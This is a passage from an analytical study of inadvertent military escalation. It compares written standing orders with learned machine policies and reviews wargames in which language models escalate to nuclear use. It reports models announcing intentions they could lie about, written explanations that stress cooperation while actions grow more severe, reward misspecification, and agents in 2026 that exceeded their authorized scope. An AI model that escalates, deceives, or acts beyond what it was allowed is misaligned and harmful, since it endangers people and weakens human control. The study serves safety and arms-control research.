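In the earlier example of two standing orders, forces that always went one alert level above each other reached the top in 4 moves. The same pair of orders can be run with delays taken from real events. McNamara heard about Maultsby's flight into Soviet airspace 102 minutes after it began, so 102 minutes is a realistic review interval for a bad day. The Soviet fighters that tried to intercept Maultsby from the second base did so 33 minutes after the first group took off. A Patriot crew had one minute. For two machines firing at each other, suppose that each takes one second to respond and that its missile flies for 30 seconds, or 31 seconds a move.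 Then

moves between reviews = 102 minutes ÷ 31 seconds = 6,120 ÷ 31 ≈ 197

| Pace of response | Time per move | Moves in 102 minutes | Time needed for 4 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet fighters, 1962 | 33 minutes | 3 | 2 hours 12 minutes |
| Patriot crew, 2003 | 1 minute | 102 | 4 minutes |
| Two machines (invented) | 31 seconds | 197 | 2 minutes 4 seconds |

McNamara would have heard in time to prevent the fourth move only at the pace of the Soviet fighters. At the pace of a Patriot crew he would have been 98 minutes late, and at machine speed 100 minutes late. Machines therefore do act faster than leaders can review, but so did trained crews. Automation takes more away from the officer on the spot than from leaders, because he can recheck the altitude or call the next battery in a minute but not in a second.

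A missile flying at 600 knots takes six minutes to cover 60 nautical miles, whether a person or a computer launched it. Attacks take effect soonest when forces are already close together, or when they use jamming or cyberattacks, which have no flight time.

### The flash crash and the "flash war"

Finance has a well-known precedent for machines interacting with other people's machines. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss by about three o'clock. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points. Two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint reconstruction that September.

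A fund company had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500 share index. The program sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms' programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, even though few new buyers had appeared. At 2:45 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price then began to recover. Economists still disagree about how much the fund's order contributed to the fall in price.

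Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who led the group that drafted its 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, uses the crash in his book *Army of None* (2018) to explain what he calls a flash war. He fears that opposing autonomous weapons could react to each other and escalate before anyone could intervene. Such a war could start the same way the crash did. Each trading program did roughly what its owner had set it to do, and no owner wanted a crash. Firms keep their programs secret from competitors, so nobody could have tested them all together beforehand, and rival navies would have the same problem.

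The comparison with the 2010 stock market flash crash holds less well for how the accident ends, and Scharre himself thinks war is more dangerous in this respect. One exchange could halt trading for everyone at once, but no comparable authority can halt two navies. The exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, whereas nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. Cheap shares attract buyers, which helps prices recover, but casualties give leaders a reason to retaliate.

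Other differences make a flash war less likely than a flash crash. Trading programs can exchange contracts thousands of times a minute at almost no cost, while weapons take time to reach their targets and run out. A flash war would also require both sides to have placed armed machines within range of each other with permission to fire, which leaders can refuse to do before any shooting starts.

### RAND's wargame

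No two countries have fought a war in which autonomous weapons made most of the decisions, so researchers have used games. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), from the American research organization RAND, describes a game set in a future where China dominates East Asia while the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it, and everyone has autonomous systems. Yuna Wong, the lead author, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the designers wanted to know whether a conflict can escalate at machine speed if machines make the decisions.

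The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, published this account of the moves in December 2020:

1. After China declared that it would impose its will on the region, the United States launched a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's AI decision-support system. It had little effect, because the carrier was not very modern.
2. American and Japanese warships held an exercise with their missile defences set to full autonomy. The Chinese side just watched.
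3. On the advice of its AI, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations, and an unmanned Japanese cargo ship sank.
5. The United States and Japan sent aircraft to hunt the submarines, and China shot down unmanned ones.
6. The United States and Japan sank a Chinese submarine with a crew aboard, causing the first deaths.
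7. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, which withdrew after suffering casualties. China declared victory.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the wargame. Its researchers also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially that the other side wants to de-escalate. Wong said the first deaths made it "a different game".

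The listed moves only partly support the idea that an autonomous weapon acts as a fixed routine. An AI chose the puzzling blockade, but the American and Japanese players themselves decided to sink the submarine. Players also deliberately changed the autonomy settings on their weapons to signal resolve. The most damaging steps look more like misjudgments of the opponent, made easier because attacking an unmanned aircraft had seemed to carry little risk.

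In RAND's explanation, the two sides had combined people and machines in opposite ways. China relied on machines for decisions but had people at risk, which RAND considered the most dangerous arrangement. The United States and Japan left more decisions to people and sent more machines to the front. This lowered the risk of escalation but let China take the initiative.

This was a single exploratory game, and since no country had such forces, the players had to imagine how the machines would behave. It can show that a sequence is possible, but not how likely it is. In early 2023, the Washington think tank CSIS ran a series of crisis simulations as a randomized trial, varying the level of AI in the scenarios. Its *Algorithmic Stability* reports no observable effect on the players' strategies. The two results are compatible, because the trial examined how people behave when they are unsure about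 a rival's AI, while RAND examined speed.

### Whether the danger makes governments careful

Altmann and Sauer think that competition will push people out of decisions to use lethal force. They quote Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only where events move faster than people can react. Work conceded that it might have to reconsider if a rival were less scrupulous. Altmann and Sauer expect an arms race that makes crises less stable, because each side has a reason to act first when weapons are expected to favor the faster side. They acknowledge one incentive for restraint, which is that autonomous weapons could kill friendly forces faster than anyone could stop them.

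Horowitz gives that incentive more weight. He argues that leaders who understand the risks of AI may become more cautious, at least in the nuclear field. In his view, a state that is confident of its second strike, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, has little reason to risk automating, while one that fears losing its missiles in the first minutes may automate to save time. He also expects users to trust a new technology too much at first and perhaps too little later. He admits that the evidence is scarce.

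The Patriot record gives some support to both sides. After the shootings, the Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, as Horowitz would expect. But the second shooting came eleven days after the first, before the lessons had changed much, and a crisis could be over in that time.

Autonomous weapons might also make leaders more willing to start wars. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation built around a game-theoretic model, finds three ways this could happen, none of them guaranteed: better prospects of winning, lower economic costs and greater political benefits from fighting. Because this escalation would be deliberate, fixing a bad routine would not prevent it.

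### Autonomy in use in 2025 and 2026

Automatic defence is the oldest and most common use of autonomous weapons. Warships and air-defence batteries can be set to engage incoming missiles without waiting for an operator, and some armoured vehicles automatically shoot down anti-tank rockets. Missile warning is also heavily automated. Ariga (2026), in *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance*, expects that sensor data on a launch over the Korean Peninsula would pass through automated processing before reaching a human decision-maker.

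Attack drones are a newer use of autonomy. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so engineers have added software that steers the drone over the last stretch after the pilot has picked a target. Kateryna Bondar estimated in a March 2025 CSIS study that drones with autonomous navigation succeed around 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent without it. These drones are not autonomous weapons by the Pentagon's definition, because a person selects the target. But jamming would also make drones that could find their own targets more useful.

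On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked several Russian air bases with drones hidden in lorries. It said that operators controlled the drones, and that some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route. The targets included bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and Posen had feared that this kind of attack would put pressure on a nuclear power. But Ukraine's leaders had approved the operation and chosen its targets long beforehand, and Russia responded with conventional missiles and drones.

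## Learned machine policies compared with written procedures

People wrote Turkey's border directive, the Navy's quarantine orders and the criteria in Patriot's computer, so an investigator can ask to see the text. Engineers can also build a machine without writing rules for its behaviour. They supply data and a way of scoring behaviour, and a training program produces a learned policy, which maps observations to actions. After training, the policy may be as fixed as any standing order, so part of the argument about autonomous weapons as fixed routines still applies. However, officials cannot read it the way McNamara could read the quarantine orders.

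### How training produces a policy

To build a policy for an air-defence battery, engineers first decide what it will observe, such as an aircraft's speed, altitude and distance from the nearest airway, and which actions it can take, such as ignoring the aircraft, warning it or firing. The policy is a formula that turns the observations into a probability for each action. The formula contains adjustable numbers called weights, from a handful in a simple policy to billions in a large language model.

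The engineers then choose how to adjust the weights. In imitation learning, they collect records of what experienced crews did. If a crew ignored an aircraft but the policy gives firing a probability of 70 percent, the training program changes the weights slightly to lower that probability, then moves on to the next record. In reinforcement learning, the policy instead runs through simulated attacks, the simulator gives each outcome a numerical reward, and the program makes actions that led to high rewards more likely.

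When the engineers are satisfied, they freeze the weights and install copies in the batteries. From then on, the same observations always produce the same probabilities for the possible actions. The action may still vary, because some policies choose at random according to those probabilities.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Most then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A user can describe a situation in a prompt and ask for a decision.

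### Point by point

| Question | Written procedure | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved it? | A staff drafts and debates it, and a commander or minister signs the text | Officials can approve the data, the reward and the test results, but not each decision that follows from them |
| Can anyone read it? | Yes, if they have the time | Engineers can print the weights, but in a large policy these seldom explain a decision |
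| What happens outside the situations foreseen? | The rule may fit badly, but a person can notice and ask | The policy still produces an output, sometimes with high confidence |
| How do people test it? | They argue over the wording and hold a few exercises a year | They run it through thousands of simulated cases, which may not resemble real ones |
| How fast does it change? | An order can change in an hour, but habits take months | Copying new weights is quick; retraining and testing them is slower |
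| Does every unit err alike? | Crews tend to make different mistakes | Copies have the same weaknesses |

Leaders can change a single item in a written order before they approve it, as when fuel came off the Navy's list of forbidden cargoes in October 1962. A learned policy has no such line to delete. Engineers could block one action with a separate written rule, but to change the policy itself they would have to alter the data or the reward and retrain it. They would then have to check that a policy retrained to let tankers through had not also started letting through other ships it used to stop.

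A written procedure can be easy to read and still have unpredictable results. Bendor and Hammond showed that simple rules can produce complicated behaviour, and practical drift can make a unit's conduct differ from its orders. But an investigator can compare the conduct with the text and say whether the fault lay in the procedure or in how the unit carried it out.

If a machine with a learned policy recorded its observations, investigators can run them through the same weights again, change one observation and see whether the decision changes. They could not do this with the crewman on the *Vincennes* who misreported the airliner's altitude.

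The last row of the table matters in a crisis because leaders have to explain incidents to the other side. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 batteries each meet a confusing aircraft in the same week. If each crew independently has a 1 percent chance of firing by mistake, the chance of at least one wrong shot is about 45 percent. Now suppose all 60 batteries run copies of one policy, the aircraft are all of the same kind, and there is a 1 percent chance that the policy misjudges that kind. Then there is a 1 percent chance that all 60 fire, and otherwise none do. The average number of wrong shots is 0.6 in both cases. The shared policy produces wrong shots in far fewer weeks, but a government can explain one mistaken shot as an accident much more easily than 60.

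### A stray airliner

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an air defense battery near a tense border has a written rule to treat an aircraft as hostile if it does not answer the radio, is flying faster than 350 knots, and is below 15,000 feet.

A second battery uses a classifier, a simple learned policy that sorts aircraft into hostile and harmless. Its engineers trained it on past tracks. Every airliner in those tracks had stayed within 5 miles of an airway, while the hostile aircraft came from exercises and mostly flew well away from one. Training therefore gave distance from the airway a large influence. The classifier calculates a score

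z = (speed − 350) ÷ 50 + (15,000 − altitude) ÷ 5,000 + (miles from airway − 10) ÷ 4

and converts it into a probability that the aircraft is hostile, 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ). It labels an aircraft hostile if the probability is above 90 percent. None of the aircraft in the table answers the radio.

| Aircraft | Speed (knots) | Altitude (feet) | Miles from airway | Written rule | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
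| Airliner climbing in its airway | 380 | 12,000 | 2 | Hostile | 31%, harmless |
| Attacker flying slowly | 340 | 12,000 | 20 | Harmless | 95%, hostile |
| Stray airliner at cruising height | 460 | 30,000 | 38 | Harmless | 99.8%, hostile |
| The same airliner after descending | 380 | 12,000 | 38 | Hostile | Over 99.9%, hostile |

The classifier does better than the written rule on the first two aircraft. The rule would classify the climbing airliner, which resembles Iran Air Flight 655, as hostile. It would also miss the attacker, which flies 10 knots below the speed threshold, and an enemy who learned the threshold could stay below it.

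The classifier labels the stray airliner hostile even at 30,000 feet, because its training data included no airliner 38 miles from an airway. Its 99.8 percent score reflects only how far the aircraft falls on the hostile side of a boundary fitted to past tracks, not the share of such aircraft that are attackers. If the crew then descends because the cabin has lost pressure, the written rule also classifies the airliner as hostile.

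Anyone reading the written rule can see that it would apply to a low airliner with a broken radio. A careful engineer could also spot the problem in this small classifier by looking at the last term of the formula. Nobody could find it that way in a model with millions of weights, so the engineers would have to think of testing the model on a stray airliner. If they did, they could add such tracks to the training data and probably correct the error in every battery.

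### Rewards that leave something out

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward and what the designers actually want. Training can exploit the mismatch without anyone noticing. Suppose engineers train a policy to defend a ship in a simulator. The reward is +10 for destroying an attacker, −1 for each missile fired and −100 for losing the ship. An approaching aircraft is an attacker with probability p, an attacker always sinks the ship if it gets through, and the ship's missiles always work. The expected reward is 10p − 1 for firing and −100p for holding fire. Firing is better when

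10p − 1 > −100p, or p > 1 ÷ 110

The policy therefore learns to shoot at any aircraft with more than about a 1 percent chance of being an attacker. No officer would sign an order to do this, but the same rule results when the reward function omits a penalty for shooting down an innocent aircraft. If the engineers notice the omission and set that penalty at 200, firing is better only when the probability that the aircraft is an attacker exceeds 201 ÷ 310, or about 65 percent.

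The second reward still leaves out the risk of starting a war, because the simulation stops once the aircraft has left or crashed. The engineers could add a penalty for that risk as well, but they would need to know how likely a shootdown is to lead to war, and historians cannot give them that probability. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues tested language models in a war game. They considered it an open research question how to turn abstract aims, such as ethical rules of engagement, into something a model can learn from.

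People can learn the wrong lesson from training too, as the Patriot crews of 2003 did. But those crews knew from life outside the exercise that allied aircraft carried people and that shooting one down would be a disaster, although nobody had scored them on it.

### Training for crises that rarely happen

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those in which it is used. Some shift is almost certain in a crisis. Worldwide alerts are rare, and no two nuclear powers have fought a large war, so designers have to train policies on exercises and simulations.

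Exercises differ from crises in ways that affect the policy. Organizers usually keep airliners away and send plenty of attackers, because the crews are there to practise. Suppose that half the unknown aircraft in the training data are attackers, and that a classifier detects 95 percent of attackers and wrongly accuses 5 percent of harmless aircraft. In the exercise, 95 percent of its alarms are correct. If only one unknown aircraft in 1,000 is an attacker during a real crisis, the same classifier with the same error rates is correct in about 2 percent of its alarms:

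(0.95 × 0.001) ÷ (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.019

Written procedures have the same problem, as Turkey's border rules did in 2015. But a pilot or watch officer following them may notice something odd and call headquarters.

Designers can give a policy a similar option by letting it pass a decision to a person. Language models differ widely in when they use that option. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), which uses "escalate" to mean referring a decision upwards, found that the thresholds for doing so in two models from the same family, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, were 38 percentage points apart. Neither a model's size nor its architecture predicted its threshold. Further training brought the models' choices close to optimal, at least on the simple yes-or-no predictions in the tests.

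### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have put language models through simulated crises more often than any other kind of learned policy. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Models may still influence those decisions by drafting the assessments and options that leaders see.

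*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which eight copies of the same model ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each combination of five models and three opening situations ten times, and scored every action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

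No model de-escalated to a statistically significant degree over the two weeks, even when the simulation opened without a conflict. From that peaceful start, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. Scores in some runs jumped by more than half in one day, and the researchers found no reliable pattern in the jumps. Nuclear attacks made up 0.2 percent of GPT-3.5's actions, none of GPT-4's, and about 7 percent of those of GPT-4-Base, a version without training from human feedback. In one run, GPT-4-Base generated the words "We have it! Let's use it" as justification for a nuclear attack.

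Rivera and colleagues had no human players to compare with the models. Lamparth and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to play a game set in a fictional crisis between American and Chinese vessels near the Taiwan Strait. Teams first recommended rules of engagement for a new AI weapon. The president then used the weapon regardless of their advice. It misfired and killed Chinese militiamen, and the teams had to plan what to do next. Three models played the same game by simulating whole teams.

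GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. GPT-3.5 was more likely to fire at Chinese vessels when the briefing included the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. It may have been following the first priority at the expense of the third. A human staff could make the same choice, but a president could ask them about it before they fired.

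In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play against one another as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Over 21 games and 329 turns, both sides chose their moves simultaneously from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Before each move, they announced what they intended to do, and they could lie.

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After one side took a nuclear step, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

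Payne also built accidents into the game. A nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15 percent chance of going one to three steps further than the player had chosen, and only that player learned it was an accident. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident raised a lesser nuclear move to that level. Only Gemini chose it deliberately. As with the American alerts of 1960 and 1973, the opponent saw an action that the other side had not fully intended.

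### What the results depend on

Time pressure made the largest difference in Payne's study. In the nine games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost every game against another model. In the twelve games with a deadline, it won 75 percent, and its median peak on the game's escalation scale rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) to 900, beyond a threat of strategic attack. A tester who had watched only the games without a deadline would have judged it safe. Payne suspects that training from human feedback sets a high threshold for escalation rather than an absolute ban, though nobody outside OpenAI, which makes the model, can check this. He also concedes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed.

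*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports 320 games played by four models, 80 for each version of the rules. In the basic version, 65 percent of games ended in war. When the researchers told the models that the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war. Game theorists would expect some of this increase, since players have less reason to keep the peace when no later round remains in which they can be punished. The tendency would still be a flaw in a model that advises on ultimatums.

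The choice of model also matters. Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 151 nuclear-policy scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation, and asked every question five times. Across the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. For every model, less than 2 percent of answers recommended actual use. A model that was forceful in one area was often not forceful in another, so a single "aggressiveness" rating would mislead a buyer.

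The country in the scenario also changed the advice. Nuclear recommendations averaged 31 percent of the total when North Korea was the state asking and 10 percent when it was the United States. An earlier benchmark found the opposite tendency. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that models in that benchmark were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. The benchmark covered crises more broadly and used different models, so both results may be right. Jensen and colleagues point out that the differences between countries may be reasonable, since some states do threaten early nuclear use.

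Changes to a prompt's wording affect language models unevenly. In a simulated dispute over Greenland, *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found that all eight models it tested escalated more when the scenario emphasised coercion. Jensen and colleagues added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike, which raised nuclear recommendations significantly in only three of eight models, by 8 percentage points at most. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) found that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could alter most models' answers more than random variation did. Models can also fail to respond to changes that should matter. Lamparth and colleagues found no significant difference in what a simulated team did when every player was described as a strict pacifist or every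 player as an aggressive sociopath.

A model can give different answers to the same question. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who consulted the same model could therefore bring their minister conflicting advice, each believing it was the model's standard answer.

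Models also behave less like humans as a crisis goes on. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students in four exercises, three of which had two rounds. The models picked the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round, but only 16 to 33 percent in the second. Every model chose significantly more severe actions in the second round. Their written explanations emphasised stability and cooperation, so someone who read only the explanations could have missed the increase in severity.

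### How far the tests carry over

One argument for learned policies is their flexibility, as with the slow attacker that the written rule missed. Another is that they can be tested many times. Historians have three worldwide American alerts to study, but a policy can go through 3,000 simulated crises in a short time, far more than any army could run with real crews to test a written procedure. If the policy took no dangerous action in any of them, and the crises were independent samples, its owners could be 95 percent confident that it would take one in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such crises, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Lamparth and colleagues, who are wary of using language models in military decisions, think such simulations could help states find ways to avoid inadvertent escalation.

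Elbaum and Panter add that dangerous behaviour may be easy to reduce. They repeated the peaceful opening of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. An instruction to consider de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear attacks. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. The finding is also a reason for concern, because a technician who raised the temperature again could roughly double escalation. The experiment covered one model and ten runs per setting, and the scores still rose over the 14 days.

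The calculation with 3,000 crises holds only for crises like the simulated ones. Under Payne's rules, the side that acted more forcefully gained ground, so a losing player had to escalate further than its opponent to recover. Real leaders can also gain by letting the other side save face, as Kennedy did in 1962. Jensen and colleagues' multiple-choice format had no option for signaling privately or asking for more information. When they reran the prompts on some models with "none of the above" added, the models chose it in 19 percent of escalation answers, mostly to combine or qualify the listed options. The study also has no human answers for comparison. Lamparth and colleagues did collect answers from human experts, but those experts knew that nobody would die as a result of their choices.

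*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) states that no method can yet verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Tests before release have also missed behavior that appeared in ordinary use. In 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which trained agents exceeded the scope that people had authorized.

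These experiments are weaker evidence about automated weapons than about AI advisers. A language model playing a president draws on its training text, which includes decades of Cold War strategy. An air-defence classifier learns one narrow task and does not choose between a blockade and a nuclear strike. The two share some weaknesses, such as dependence on conditions that nobody thought to vary, but the rate at which GPT-5.2 escalates under a deadline cannot be used to estimate how often a classifier will misjudge an airliner.

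Engineers can also learn more about the classifier by trying to prove how it will behave. Lamparth and colleagues note that mathematical methods for such proofs work for smaller, specialised systems but not at the scale of the leading language models. An engineer might try to prove that the classifier in the airliner example never labels an aircraft above 25,000 feet as hostile. The attempt would fail and reveal the problem with stray airliners before any airliner had strayed, but only if someone thought to test for it.

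## Ways to limit what routines and machines do in a crisis

Someone has to think of stray airliners before engineers can correct a classifier's mistake about them. Most remedies for dangerous routines depend on the same kind of foresight. Each remedy has to remove or weaken at least one of the four conditions for routine-driven escalation: an action is fixed in advance, leaders did not foresee it, an adversary sees it, and the adversary either believes it was intentional or answers with a routine of its own.

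### Inside one government

Leaders can remove the second condition, their own ignorance, by learning the plans before a crisis. This takes little except time, but what one official learns may not reach the person who decides. McNamara had reviewed the Cuba plans before the missile crisis, but Kennedy still did not know how long an invasion would take to prepare. No president could absorb a whole alert list, but he could learn which steps outsiders would notice. A recall of personnel put both the 1960 and 1973 alerts in the news, so an aide who had read the 1960 file could have warned Kissinger.

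A government can also review scheduled flights and tests when a crisis starts. Staff list everything due in the next few weeks that the adversary could detect, and a senior official decides which items go ahead. This also weakens the first condition, because nothing on the list happens by default. On 2 March 2022, days after President Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on special alert, Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin postponed a test of a Minuteman III missile. The Air Force launches these tests from Vandenberg, where it had launched an Atlas in October 1962 without ExComm noticing. The postponement is evidence that a review is feasible, but nobody can show that the 2022 test would have alarmed Russia or that postponing it prevented anything.

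Cancelling all routine operations in a crisis would be a mistake. The cuts to U-2 flights over Cuba in September 1962 avoided an incident but delayed the discovery of the missiles. For some tests, it is enough to notify the other side in advance, as Russia did before it tested its new Sarmat missile in April 2022.

Planners can write a pause into an order, so that a unit stops at a stated point and continues only if it receives a new order. The best evidence for such pauses comes from 1962, when Kennedy reserved for himself the decision to order a reprisal, which never took place. Truman's instructions to MacArthur did not include a pause. A clause suspending them if Chinese troops appeared would have returned the decision to Truman in November 1950. If communications fail, however, the enemy may destroy a unit while it waits for permission.

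Standing down is the remedy with the least evidence. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered American bombers off alert, and crews began unloading them the next day. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar steps on 5 October. This shows that a force can stand down quickly, but US-Soviet relations were good at the time. In a crisis, the side that stood down first would be exposed for a period that rehearsal could shorten but not eliminate.

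### Agreements on encounters

In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. Five years later the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement. Under it, captains may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights on their bridges. Aircraft may not perform aerobatics over ships or drop objects dangerously close to them. Arkhipov described much the same actions around B-59. The two navies report incidents through their attachés and meet every year to discuss them.

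The agreement leaves each navy's routines in place but makes them look less like the start of an attack, which addresses the fourth condition. It restricted the two navies only slightly, partly because the Americans refused a Soviet proposal for fixed minimum distances. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones, in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), credited it with a large fall in serious incidents. Commonly quoted American figures are more than 100 a year in the late 1960s and about 40 a year afterwards. Relations between the two governments also improved in the early 1970s, which could explain the fall. But the number stayed low in the early 1980s, when relations were bad again, which is evidence that the agreement helped.

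The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement does little when leaders want a confrontation. In February 1988, two Soviet warships deliberately bumped the American ships *Yorktown* and *Caron*, which had entered waters the Soviet Union claimed in the Black Sea. In April 2016, with the agreement still in force, Russian jets flew within about 30 feet of the American destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic.

Admiral Crowe, who had reviewed the *Vincennes* case the year before, signed the US-Soviet Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities in Moscow in June 1989. It covers straying into the other side's territory, dangerous use of lasers, disruption of operations in agreed areas of special caution, and interference with command networks. It also gives crews radio frequencies and phrases to use. Under the agreement, a pilot in Maultsby's position would have had an agreed way to tell Soviet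 controllers that he was lost, and they would have had an agreed way to answer. There is little public evidence of how often crews have used these procedures.

Twenty-one navies adopted the voluntary Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea in Qingdao, China, in April 2014. It offers standard signals and advises captains not to point weapons or fire-control radars at other ships. It does not bind coast guards or fishing militias, which do much of the harassing in the South China Sea. American admirals have described most of their encounters with Chinese warships since then as professional, but in September 2018 a Chinese destroyer passed within about 45 yards of the American destroyer *Decatur* near a disputed reef. In the air, where the code applies only weakly, the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the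 decade before. The code helps crews communicate when they want to avoid an accident, but it does not stop crews who have been ordered to intimidate.

### Hotlines

During the missile crisis, letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and Khrushchev broadcast his final acceptance over the radio to save time. The two governments opened a direct teletype link in August 1963. A hotline also addresses the fourth condition, because it lets a leader explain an action before the other side responds.

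On 8 June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, American carrier aircraft flew towards Egypt to help the ship. Soviet commanders might have thought they were joining the war, so President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, what the planes were for. But a leader can explain only what he knows about, and a hotline would not have helped Kennedy with Maultsby's flight because he did not know about it until McNamara telephoned him, when the plane had already left Soviet airspace.

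The other side also has to answer, and several governments have refused:

- **November 2015:** Russia suspended military contacts with Turkey on the day of the shootdown.
- **February 2016 to January 2018:** North Korea did not answer South Korea's calls on the border hotline.
- **April 2001:** after the collision off Hainan, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials.
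- **February 2023:** China's defence minister declined a call from Austin on the day an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

In these cases the line was working. A government may refuse a call to show anger, or its officials may not dare to speak before their leaders have agreed on a position. Lower-level lines can work better. On 10 May 2025, after four days of strikes between India and Pakistan, the Pakistani director of military operations called his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to stop firing that afternoon. Diplomats had also been at work, so the call may have settled only the details.

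### Limits built into machines

The table puts George's seven requirements of crisis management to an autonomous weapon. The first column shortens his wording.

| Requirement | What engineers can build | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential control | Human approval before each shot; a recall signal | Jamming can block both |
| Pauses | Permission to fire that expires unless someone renews it | The force is exposed during the pause |
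| Clear demonstrations | Launches in small, visible numbers | The adversary cannot see whether the weapon has permission to fire |
| Coordination with diplomacy | Areas and targets that commanders can change by radio | Somebody must connect the latest offer to the weapon's settings |
| Confidence and discrimination | Narrow target criteria; repeated tests | Conditions that nobody thought to test |
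| No pressure on the opponent to escalate | A list of targets it may never attack | Staff must know which radars and submarines belong on it |
| No impression of large-scale war | A cap on the number launched | A small number can still look like a first wave |

The second requirement is the easiest to engineer, and weapons that fire without an operator have had time limits for over a century. A Hague convention of 1907 required unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them. Mines still drifted ashore on neutral coasts in the First World War. Under a 1996 protocol on landmines, no more than 10 percent of the anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than 1 in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. Some mines can therefore outlast their time limit, and even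 30 days is too long for a crisis that lasts thirteen days.

A cap on engagements addresses machine speed more directly. Suppose that a machine may attack n times before an officer has to renew its permission, and that the opposing machine fires first and afterwards only in reply. The most moves they can make is

2n + 1

With n = 1, the cap allows three moves, however fast the machines are, compared with the 197 that fit into McNamara's 102 minutes. In the earlier example, where two alert orders each go one level above the other, three moves end at level 4, one level below the top. The cap works even if only one side adopts it.

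A ship with a cap of one would not survive ten incoming missiles. Engineers would have to exempt missiles from the cap but keep it for crewed aircraft and ships. The weapon would then have to distinguish missiles from crewed aircraft and ships, which Patriot computers twice failed to do in 2003.

Human approval adds little if the crew trusts the screen, as the Patriot crews did. The approver needs a source of information that the machine does not use, such as a second radar or a telephone line to the neighbouring battery.

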